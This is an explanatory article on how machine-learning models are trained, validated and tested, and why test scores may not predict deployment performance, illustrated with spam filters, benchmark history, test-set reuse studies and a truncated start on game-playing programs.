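# Training, test and deployment data in machine learning, and why real-world tasks are harder to test for than games or recommendations

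## What training, validation, test and deployment data are for

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input with its right answer, called the label, and the program searches a large family of possible rules for one that reproduces the labels. The rule it settles on is called the model. People already know the answers to these examples and want the model for new inputs, so researchers judge it on examples that its developers kept out of training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that machine learning "turns on one simple trick": split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part.

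Developers already have both of those parts, but they do not have the cases they are building the system to handle. A test score is useful only to the extent that it predicts performance on those cases. Whether it does is partly a statistical question, which has a precise answer. It also depends on where the test cases came from and what the score measures, and those questions usually have much less precise answers.

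### Four kinds of data in one spam filter

A spam filter, for example, can be trained on *Spambase* (1999), a collection of 4,601 emails that Mark Hopkins, Erik Reeber, George Forman and Jaap Suermondt donated to the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. Each email appears as 57 numbers: 48 word frequencies (for "remove", "order", "internet" and so on), six character frequencies and three measures of how long the runs of capital letters are. Each also has a label, 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail. The spam came from the donors' postmaster and from people who had filed it, and the wanted mail came from filed work and personal messages. Models fitted to this collection typically misclassify about 7 percent of it.

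Suppose a developer shuffles the collection and splits it into parts of 2,601, 1,000 and 1,000 messages. The 2,601 messages are the training set, which the program uses to fit the model's parameters. In a simple filter, the parameters are 57 weights, one for each number, and a message goes to the spam folder when the weighted sum of its numbers passes a threshold. Fitting means adjusting the weights until the filter makes few mistakes on the training messages.

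The developer uses the first 1,000 held-back messages, the validation set, to make choices that fitting leaves open. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) illustrates why this is needed with K nearest neighbours, a method that gives a new message the majority label of the K training messages most like it. With K = 1, the method makes no mistakes on the training set, because each training message is most like itself. With K = 2,601, every message gets whichever label is more common in the training set. A good K lies somewhere between, but the developer can't use the training score to find it, because that score is always best at K = 1. The developer therefore scores each K on the validation set and keeps the best.

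The winner's validation score then makes it look better than it is. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once: with enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's eye. If twenty versions of the filter all have a true error rate of 7 percent and make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will typically have an error rate of about 5.5 percent on 1,000 validation messages. For an unbiased estimate, the developer needs messages that played no part in any choice, and these are the last 1,000, the test set. If the developer looks at the test score and then goes back to change the model, the test set has become a validation set. This problem grows when a whole field shares one test set for years.

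The literature uses these terms more loosely than they are defined here. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states its theorem about fresh examples for a "validation set", and image recognition researchers have long reported their final results on data also called a validation set. Whether the examples influenced the model matters more than what the set is called. When examples are too scarce for a separate validation set, developers often use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the training examples into k parts, fit the model k times with a different part left out each time, and average the k scores on the parts left out.

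The fourth kind, deployment data, is the messages that arrive once the filter is running. In Seldin's formal account of supervised learning, the learner receives labelled examples and returns a rule. New pairs of input and answer then arise, but "only X is observed", where X is the input. The University of Cambridge's student handout *Dataset splitting* divides a machine-learning project into four phases, the last of which is "use", and notes that research usually doesn't discuss this phase even though it is the purpose of the other three. The EU's AI Act makes the same division in its definitions, which were adopted in 2024 and are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data is for "fitting its learnable parameters", validation data is for tuning the other parameters, and testing data is for "an independent evaluation" before the system reaches the market. The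 Act's term for the data used after that is input data, which it defines as whatever the system receives and bases an output on, without mentioning a right answer.

When a spam filter is deployed, nobody has yet written the messages it will classify. A log accumulates later, but it is mostly unlabeled, and the labels it does have are biased because users report spam that reached the inbox, while few search the spam folder for legitimate messages they didn't know about. Even a complete log would cover only past messages, and the filter has to classify new ones. Developers can get a little closer to this situation by choosing how to split their data. The usual advice is to shuffle it, but Seldin notes that with a time-ordered series one may prefer to train on the earlier items and validate on the later ones, to see how much performance drops over time.

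### True risk and average loss

Write f for the model, X for an input and Y for its right answer. A loss function ℓ(f(X), Y) puts a number on each outcome. The usual one for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let P be the target distribution, the probability distribution of the cases on which one wants the model to do well. The true risk of f is its expected loss on that distribution:

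R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows P.

Under zero-one loss this is the probability that the filter gets the next message wrong. No one can compute it, because no one knows P. What a developer can compute is the average loss on n labelled test cases, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Testing on held-back data always means calculating R̂ and using it as an estimate of R. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that this step "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

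The choice of ℓ determines what the score measures. Zero-one loss treats marking a job offer as spam and letting an advertisement through as equal mistakes. The donors of the spam collection called false positives, meaning wanted mail marked as spam, "very undesirable". When they insisted on having none, 20 to 25 percent of the spam got through. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade for nothing costs 2,000. On those figures, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. In a house worth 10,000,000, the best threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000. The best rule differs even with the same device and readings, because the loss depends on the user's circumstances.

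### What 10,000 test cases can establish

How far can R̂ lie from R by bad luck alone? If the test cases are independent draws from P and the model is already fixed, each case works like one toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(f). The test score is the share of wrongs in n tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often such a share can stray. In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) derive for a single classifier in their lecture notes, it is

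Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

To turn this into a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated probability of failure δ and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. With n = 10,000, the fraction is 3.69/20,000 ≈ 0.000184, and its square root is 0.0136. A test set of 10,000 cases therefore measures accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the filter sorts 93 percent of 10,000 fresh messages correctly, the estimated range for its true accuracy is 91.6 to 94.4 percent. A range calculated this way misses the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty.

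The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The developer with 1,000 test messages gets a margin of 4.3 points, which is little help in telling a filter with 7 percent errors from one with 5 percent. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50 percent, where chance variation is greatest. Recht and colleagues use an exact binomial interval and get at most ±1 point from 10,000 cases. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the normal approximation and also gets 10,000 cases for a one-point margin. The chapter's figure using Hoeffding's inequality is roughly 15,000, which guards against an error in only one direction. Guarding against both takes about 18,400. At an error rate of 7 percent, the normal approximation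 gives a margin of only half a point for 10,000 cases.

The formula for the test score does not depend on the number of parameters, the size of the training set, the method of fitting or the shape of P. A guarantee based on the training score has to hold for every rule the program might have picked, because the program chose its rule by looking at those same examples. The guarantee therefore weakens as the family of rules grows richer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give its margin as √(C(d + ln(1/δ))/m), where m is the number of training examples, C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of that richness. For large neural networks, according to Dive into Deep Learning, such guarantees may require trillions of examples on tasks where the networks in fact do well after thousands. A fresh test set avoids this problem, which largely explains why practitioners rely on it.

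The bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model is independent of the test cases. Training on the test cases is the most obvious violation, but leakage, meaning any information that reaches the system in training and would be missing in use, has the same effect. For example, if a random split puts forty of a chain letter's fifty near-identical copies in the training set and ten in the test set, the filter has in effect seen the answers to those ten. The second assumption is that the test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Ten copies of a letter are closer to one observation than to ten, so a test set full of duplicates is effectively smaller than it looks.

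The third assumption, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, matters when losses are measured in money. If the loss can range up to some larger amount, the margin grows in proportion to that amount. For example, if the fire alarm's loss is measured in kroner, with a worst case of 3,000,000, then 10,000 test readings determine its average cost per reading only to within about 41,000 kroner, twenty times the cost of a false alarm. Sharper inequalities exist for losses that are nearly always small, but they can't make up for a test set in which the ruinous case never occurs.

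### Three gaps between a score and what one wants to know

Hoeffding's bound deals with sampling error and nothing else. To see what remains, let Q be the distribution that the test cases really came from, which may or may not be the target distribution P. By simple addition and subtraction, the true risk in use minus the average loss on the training set equals the sum of these differences:

- overfitting: R̂(f) on the test set − R̂(f) on the training set
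- sampling error: R(f) under Q − R̂(f) on the test set
- distribution shift: R(f) under P − R(f) under Q

The overfitting term follows a decomposition by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and the separation of sampling from shift follows one by Recht and colleagues.

Overfitting is the gap between training score and test score. A filter that stores every training message and looks up the answer has a perfect training score but can't classify new messages. Milder cases are more common. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fit curves to a handful of points and find that a polynomial of degree 3 is a better choice than one of degree 10, because it has a smaller error on new points even though the degree 10 curve passes closer to the training points. Developers have both scores, so they can measure the gap by subtracting one from the other. Overfitting is the best understood of the three gaps and probably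 the least dangerous.

The spam collection shows how distribution shift can create a gap between a filter's test score and its score in use, a problem its donors point out. Because the wanted mail came from a few people's own files, the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 are strong signs that a message is not spam. A filter will learn these clues, and they will raise its test score, since a random split puts George's correspondence in both the training and test sets. The same clues are worthless in the mailbox of someone who knows no George. A larger test set from the same files would only measure accuracy on those people's mail more precisely. The donors suggest hiding such clues from the program or gathering wanted mail from a very wide range of people, unless the aim is a personal filter for George. In that case, the test data match the mail the filter will handle, and the clues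 are useful.

A change in proportions is enough to create this gap. Suppose a filter misses 10 percent of spam and wrongly blocks 5 percent of wanted mail. Its error rate is 7 percent when spam makes up 40 percent of the traffic and 9 percent when spam makes up 80 percent, even though it handles each kind of message as well as before. A developer who knows the new proportions can correct for this. In general, developers can't make such a correction, because the test set contains no cases from P with which to measure the difference. They also can't tell by inspection whether the two distributions match. Recht and colleagues remark that researchers typically lack a precise definition of either distribution, which makes it hard to argue that two collections of complicated objects such as photographs follow the same one.

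The sum leaves out one remaining gap. Each of its terms uses the same loss ℓ and the same labels, so all of them could be zero while the score measured the wrong thing. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, such as whether an intelligence test measures intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the idea to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, where they treat a test score as a measurement. If the test cases are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough, the score is a valid measure of expected error on one specific learning problem, which they call internal validity. They write the inference to any broader claim as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the conclusion I only together with further assumptions A, which need their own evidence.

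For the filter, M is agreement with labels that a postmaster and some colleagues assigned in the 1990s. People would like to conclude that the filter spares its users unwanted mail without hiding what they want to read. That conclusion assumes, among other things, that "spam" is one thing, but the donors' own description includes advertisements, get-rich schemes, chain letters and pornography, and some readers want newsletters that others consider junk. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw on David Schlangen's distinction between a task as people describe it, such as "language translation", and the task as a data set embodies it, such as English texts paired with German versions. Someone has to argue that the pairs adequately represent the task described. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing, in which one defines the intended inference, lists the conditions under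 which it would be valid, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the claim to fit the evidence. In one of their cases, a government might choose between weather forecasting models by their scores on a shared test. They hold that this is justified only if the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions that depend on the forecasts.

### Five conditions for a useful test

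The size of these gaps and the harm they do vary a great deal with the task. Five conditions make a test score a better guide to how a model will perform in use. Each is a matter of degree, and a task may meet only some of them.

1. Test cases come from the same source as the cases in use. A firm that tests its filter on a random sample of last week's mail to its staff, and then runs it on this week's mail to the same staff, comes close.
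2. One can score success exactly. A postcode on an envelope has one correct reading, whereas two experienced managers may disagree over whether a reply to a customer's complaint was a good one.
3. Fresh cases are cheap. A clerk who labels a handwritten digit every second or two can produce a new test set of 10,000 within a working day, while a lender who wants to know which ten-year loans will fail may have to wait ten years.
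4. The system's outputs do not change later cases. A forecast of rain leaves the weather as it was, but a filter that blocks a certain phrase gives spammers a reason to stop using it.
5. Errors are small and reversible. An advertisement in the inbox costs its reader one keystroke, and a fire that the alarm missed may cost the house.

Unlike the other four conditions, the condition about errors doesn't make the score more accurate, but it reduces the harm from an inaccurate score. When mistakes do little harm, a developer can release the system, count its errors and fix them, so that use tests what the held-back data could not. When mistakes do serious harm, the developer has to rely far more on the score obtained before release, and chance alone limits how reliable that score can be. Suppose the fire alarm misses no fire in 10,000 independent test readings. At 95 percent confidence, that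 result is still compatible with up to about 3 missed fires per 10,000 readings, or an average loss of up to some 900 kroner per reading.

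## How the held-out test set became standard, and why it worked

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on characters it had chosen itself. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how Frank Rosenblatt tested the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, on rotated and distorted versions of just two artificial shapes, an E and an X. Because the laboratories used different characters, their results couldn't show whose method was better.

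Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs proposed a remedy in a conference paper, which Nagy (2010) dates to March 1959 in *Document Systems Analysis*. They had built a scanner that turned handwritten symbols into punch cards. According to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), they used it to record 1,800 characters, the 26 letters and ten digits as written by each of fifty people. Other laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, but warned that a formal standard ought to be "certainly more complete than this data of mine".

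Tests on the shared cards soon revealed a large discrepancy. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4 percent of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated it on their own data, it recognised 19.6 percent. Bledsoe then ran the method on Highleyman's characters, fitting it to 40 of the writers and testing it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split into training and test data. The split was careful because it divided the data by writer, so every test character came from someone whose writing the method had not been fitted to. But the ten test writers supplied only 360 characters. Even if those were independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

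### Speech, flowers and a funding agency

Shared tests became established in the 1980s, as much because of funding as because of statistics. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had given AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s with few conditions, and the results disappointed it. In 1986 its programme manager Charles Wayne won new funding for speech recognition with a plan in which every group would work on the same defined task with the same data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body with no stake in the outcome, would score the results. Researchers now call this the common task framework. Kenneth Church, who worked in the field, called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" because funders could follow its progress on a chart. Some participants complained that it was like being back in first grade, but Church recalled that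 researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour.

One product of the programme was TIMIT, a speech collection named after Texas Instruments and MIT, which first came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It holds about five hours of speech, ten sentences from each of 630 people, already divided into training and test parts. The speakers were mostly Texas Instruments employees, 70 percent of them men and 92 percent white, so a good score on TIMIT was evidence of how well a system recognised speech from people like them.

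Academic machine learning got its common data more casually. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting data sets on a public server, which became the UCI repository, the source of the spam collection described earlier. Researchers used it because it was easy and let them compare their results with published ones. Most of the sets were small. The most popular, *Iris*, has measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Holding back a third of the flowers leaves 50 test cases and a margin of 19 points.

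### How MNIST removed a shift

The makers of a data set can decide what a test measures by how they divide the examples. NIST collected handwritten digits in two batches. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits, and about 500 high school students wrote the test digits. *Machine-assisted human classification of segmented characters for OCR testing and training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1993) describes the students' batch of 58,000 digits, which NIST prepared for a conference on reading census forms by machine.

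A program that did well on the Census Bureau employees' digits and badly on the students' might have failed to learn what a 7 looks like, or it might have learned too exactly how the employees write a 7. Burges, Cortes and LeCun wanted to compare learning methods, and this split didn't let them distinguish the two failures. They argued that sensible conclusions require that a result "be independent of the choice of training set and test", so they mixed the batches and divided the mixture again. This produced MNIST, whose usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

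Mixing the two populations was right for their purpose, but it removed a useful feature of NIST's division, which had imitated deployment, perhaps by accident. Developers had built a reader on one population's handwriting and then tried it on another's. MNIST can't reveal a failure to carry over from one population to the other, because its training and test sets each contain both. A high score shows that a method can learn digits from a sample and recognise more digits from the same sample, but not whether a reader trained on office workers' handwriting can read teenagers' handwriting.

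Progress was fast. By February 1999, LeCun's informal web page of results listed error rates from 12 percent for a simple linear classifier to 0.7 percent for a combination of neural networks. Freiesleben and Zezulka put current accuracy at about 99.87 percent, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits.

ImageNet applied the same design to photographs on a far larger scale. Its creators searched the web for pictures matching nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and about 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, checked whether each picture matched its noun. A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories, 118 of them dog breeds. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, became known for its results on this test. Researchers who lacked the computing power for ImageNet often used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures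 in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, and each may have involved many more unpublished trials on the same test images.

### Why reuse ought to mislead

Statisticians had warned against repeatedly refining a classifier using the same test data. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook calls this "training on the testing data", and a later standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

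A University of Cambridge handout on splitting data illustrates the danger with a story. A developer has 1,000 items in two equally common classes and holds back 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68 percent of these right, and the developer's own method gets 64. The developer changes a setting and gets 62. On the eighth experiment the score is 77, and the developer stops and reports a large improvement. Suppose that both methods reliably classify 40 percent of all cases and guess at random on the rest. Both would then have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and each change of setting would only change which guesses happen to be right. If 40 of the 100 test items are of the reliable kind, a single try has a nearly 5 percent chance of reaching 77, and eight independent tries have about a 30 percent chance of reaching it at least once.

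A larger test set helps a great deal with this kind of luck. Suppose a developer fixes k models in advance and scores them all on the same n cases. The chance that at least one score strays by ε or more is at most k times the chance for a single model:

Pr(some score strays by ε or more) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²), which gives ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 models, 10,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, ln(2k/δ) = ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00053, whose square root is 0.023. The margin is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. It holds for all 1,000 scores at once, including the best one. A million models would widen it only to 3.0 points, because the margin depends on k through a logarithm.

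That calculation assumes the developer chooses all 1,000 models before seeing any score. In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next. A score on 10,000 cases can take 10,001 different values, and each could lead to a different second model. After two scores, there could be about 100 million different third models. The guarantee has to cover every model the developer might have ended up with, so by the thousandth round the formula gives a margin of 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

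Such a margin is a worst case, but a simple example shows that the danger is real. If someone submits 1,000 sets of coin-toss answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the luckiest set will score about 51.6 percent. If they then reverse every set that scored below 50 percent, the sets will be right on about 50.4 percent of the test cases on average, and a majority vote of all 1,000 will be right on about 60 percent. On new cases the vote will still be right only about half the time, because the apparent gain of ten points comes from one adaptive step, using the test scores to decide which sets to reverse.

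Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and three colleagues published a defence against overfitting to reused test data in 2015, which *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains. Analysts do whatever they like with the training data, but they consult the held-back data only through an algorithm that satisfies differential privacy, a condition from research on protecting personal records. It requires that no single record have much influence on the answer. An analyst who can't detect the influence of single test cases can't fit a model to them either. The protection weakens slowly with each query, and the number of safe queries grows roughly as the square of the number of held-back cases.

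Blum and Hardt, in *The Ladder* (2015), proposed a simpler rule for contests. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the best score so far by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. The coin-tosser then learns almost nothing, because hardly any of the 1,000 submissions would get a new score. Blum and Hardt tried their rule on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. The resulting rankings were very close to Kaggle's original ones, which was reassuring about Kaggle's method and an early sign that ordinary contestants do not behave like the coin-tosser.

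### New test sets for old benchmarks

To find out whether years of reuse had spoiled the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, Recht and colleagues made new ones, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that its makers had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions, and ended with 10,000 pictures. They then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new sets.

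| Data set | Model | Accuracy on old set | Accuracy on new set | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
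| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model's accuracy fell on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equals roughly five years of progress. Sampling error could account for only about one point. But the models ranked in almost the same order as they had on the original pictures.

Recht and colleagues found that the newest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If reuse of the old tests had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest series of published scores to learn from. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test with about 1.1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, but they concede that their data can't rule out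 a form of overfitting that affects every model by the same amount.

Small changes in how pictures are chosen can make a test harder. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled pictures, varying the share of workers who had accepted each picture as an example of its class. On the pictures that workers accepted most readily (93 percent on average), models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. With an average of 85 percent they scored 3 points lower, and with 73 percent, the closest match to the original, almost 12 points lower. Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of this last drop came from the matching itself, because with only ten or so votes per picture, some doubtful pictures were accepted more often by chance and ended up in the test. On either account, a detail of data collection that few ImageNet users would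 think to ask about changed accuracy by more than most of the inventions since AlexNet.

Why would the order survive when the scores don't? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and no more. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

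Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

With σ = 1, two classifiers with skills 1 and 2 score 76 and 92 percent when μ = 0, and 64 and 86 percent when μ rises to 0.5. Both scores fall, but the better classifier's falls less and the order stays the same, as in the real data. The order can't change in this model because the classifiers differ only in skill.

There is also a statistical reason, which emerged from a similar exercise with MNIST. Its makers had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced MNIST back to the NIST files and reconstructed the other 50,000, which no one had used to tune a model. Error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable after 25 years of use. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to researchers comparing classifiers on the same digits. A hard digit counts against both models, so it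 cancels out of the comparison. Suppose two models each make 7 percent errors on 10,000 cases. If they are scored on separate test sets, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If they share a test set and exactly one of them is wrong on only 1 percent of the cases, the margin falls to about 0.2 points.

### What 120 competitions add

Two image collections and one set of digits are a small sample. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied a larger one, drawn from Kaggle contests, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. A typical Kaggle contest divides its test cases at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for all of them without knowing which are which. During the contest they see only their public score, and the private score decides the winner. Because the split is random, the gap between the two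 scores measures the effect of reuse with almost none of the distribution shift that weakened the evidence from the rebuilt image sets.

The researchers studied 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 that used plain accuracy. In nearly all of those, public and private scores agreed well, even in a contest on predicting voting with 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four largest contests showed deviations of about one point, but the public score was too high in only one of them. A stricter statistical test found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to matter for most purposes.

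Five of the 34 contests had large gaps, and each had a flawed test set. One was not split at random. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had small public or private parts, of 90, 100 and 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum and conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse of test sets.

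Individual contestants can still mislead themselves by tuning to the public leaderboard. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson that drew nearly 2,000 participants, the team that was first on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team's members said they had "played" the public board by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise their score. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI systems on old Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. Kaggle contestants also have a reason to distrust the public score, because they know a hidden one will decide the prize. CIFAR-10 users had no hidden score to worry about, so the CIFAR-10 result is more surprising than the Kaggle one.

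Nobody has settled why reusing test sets did so little harm. Researchers may have unintentionally followed something like the Ladder rule, since they tend to publish and build on only clear improvements over the best known result. Recht and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the models people try are so similar that their effective number is far smaller than the number of submissions. They found little evidence to favour either explanation.

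### Rankings carry over and accuracy figures do not

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that accompanies his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers were supposed to keep the test set locked away until the end, but they used it repeatedly and the method still worked. Hardt argues that it worked because the ranking of models carries over from one data set to another, even though their accuracy figures do not.

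The rebuilt test sets were meant to resemble the originals. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) put the claim to a harder test with a data set designed to be unlike ImageNet in everything but size. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, but its classes are arbitrary nouns that do not occur in ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels. A classifier trained to tell ImageNet pictures from ImageNot pictures was right 97 percent of the time.

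Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine neural network designs that had marked stages of progress on ImageNet, from AlexNet to recent ones such as ConvNeXt, and trained each from scratch on the new data. Because they knew which ranking they hoped to see, they committed in advance to the same limited tuning budget for every design. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their gains relative to AlexNet matched almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99.

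This is strong evidence that the inventions of the ImageNet years really improved image classification and would have looked like improvements on other data. But the nine designs were landmarks from a decade of rapid progress, which makes them fairly easy to rank. In practice, people often have to choose between designs that perform about equally well, and the evidence is weaker for those choices. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same nine designs on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

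The experiment also compares designs, each retrained on the new data. This comparison is useful to an engineer who has labelled pictures of machine parts and wants to know which kind of network to train on them. Someone buying a finished system needs to know how often it will be wrong, which a ranking doesn't show. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place on the new pictures, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. Shirali and Hardt's *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* likewise found that models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on a version of it recreated from web captions.

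### How far the evidence reaches

All these data sets pose the same kind of problem. Each case has one input and a recorded correct answer from a fixed list or scale. The system answers once, and its answer has no effect on the next case. ImageNot changed the pictures, the classes and the quality of the labels, but kept this format. The Kaggle study covers many more subjects, but only classification contests. The evidence for stable rankings therefore comes from fixed prediction tasks, and Salaudeen and Hardt caution against extending it to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring a model's capabilities.

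Rankings have failed to carry over even within that family. In the 1990s, support vector machines, a rival method, did about as well as neural networks on NIST's digits, which helped turn researchers away from neural networks. On ImageNet, which had far more data and more varied pictures, neural networks were clearly better. ImageNot matched ImageNet in size, so it can't show whether its ranking would hold after a change of that kind. Kornblith and colleagues, whose work Salaudeen and Hardt discuss, found that ImageNet accuracy generally predicted accuracy on other image collections well, but that the order of models did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older collections.

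Changing the task can do more damage than changing the images. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) tests how well ImageNet networks' measures of similarity between two images match human ratings. The match improves with ImageNet accuracy up to a point and then worsens, so the top ImageNet model would have been a poor choice for this task. On one standard set of distorted photographs, shallow networks and networks whose training had stopped early did best.

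The difficulty model of Recht and colleagues suggests why, since it keeps the order of classifiers fixed by giving each a single skill. Suppose instead that replying to customers takes two skills, getting the facts right and striking the right tone. One system scores 90 on facts and 60 on tone, and another scores 70 and 85. If facts count for 70 percent of the total, the first system wins by 81 to 74.5. If tone counts for 70 percent, the second wins by 80.5 to 69. Whoever builds the test has to choose the weights, and a firm with different customers may need the opposite ranking.

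## Chess, Go and video games: when the rules supply the test

The developer of a chess program can skip three steps that a spam filter requires: collecting messages, having people label them and holding some back for testing. The rules of chess define every legal position, and there are far too many to memorise. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning programs and games, puts the number at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, or Japanese chess. Two strong programs playing each other therefore soon reach positions that are new to both. The rules also determine who won, so nobody has to label anything. People use chess programs to play chess, so a match is a sample of that use.

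### From Samuel's checkers to AlphaZero

Arthur Samuel of IBM was using these advantages in the 1950s, while other laboratories were collecting handwriting. His checkers program judged a position by a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces, and looked a few moves ahead. To find good weights, he had two copies of the program play each other, one adjusting its weights as it played and the other keeping its weights fixed. When the adjusting copy won, the fixed copy took on its weights. This is self-play, in which a program produces its own training examples by playing against itself or its earlier versions. The matches also served as a validation set, since their results determined which weights to keep.

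Matches against people were harder to interpret, because people play few games. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong human player. The win became famous, but Nealey won the rematch. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Hoeffding's inequality gives a six-game score a margin of error of 55 percentage points. IBM's engineers could also adjust the program between games, so the match did not test one fixed system. It showed that a machine could beat the best human player under tournament conditions, but it was far too short to measure which was stronger.

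Deep Blue's knowledge of chess came mostly from people, who had designed the features it used to judge positions. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, started with only the rules. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards for one's own actions instead of from labelled examples, and in AlphaZero the only reward is the result of the game. Training repeats these steps:

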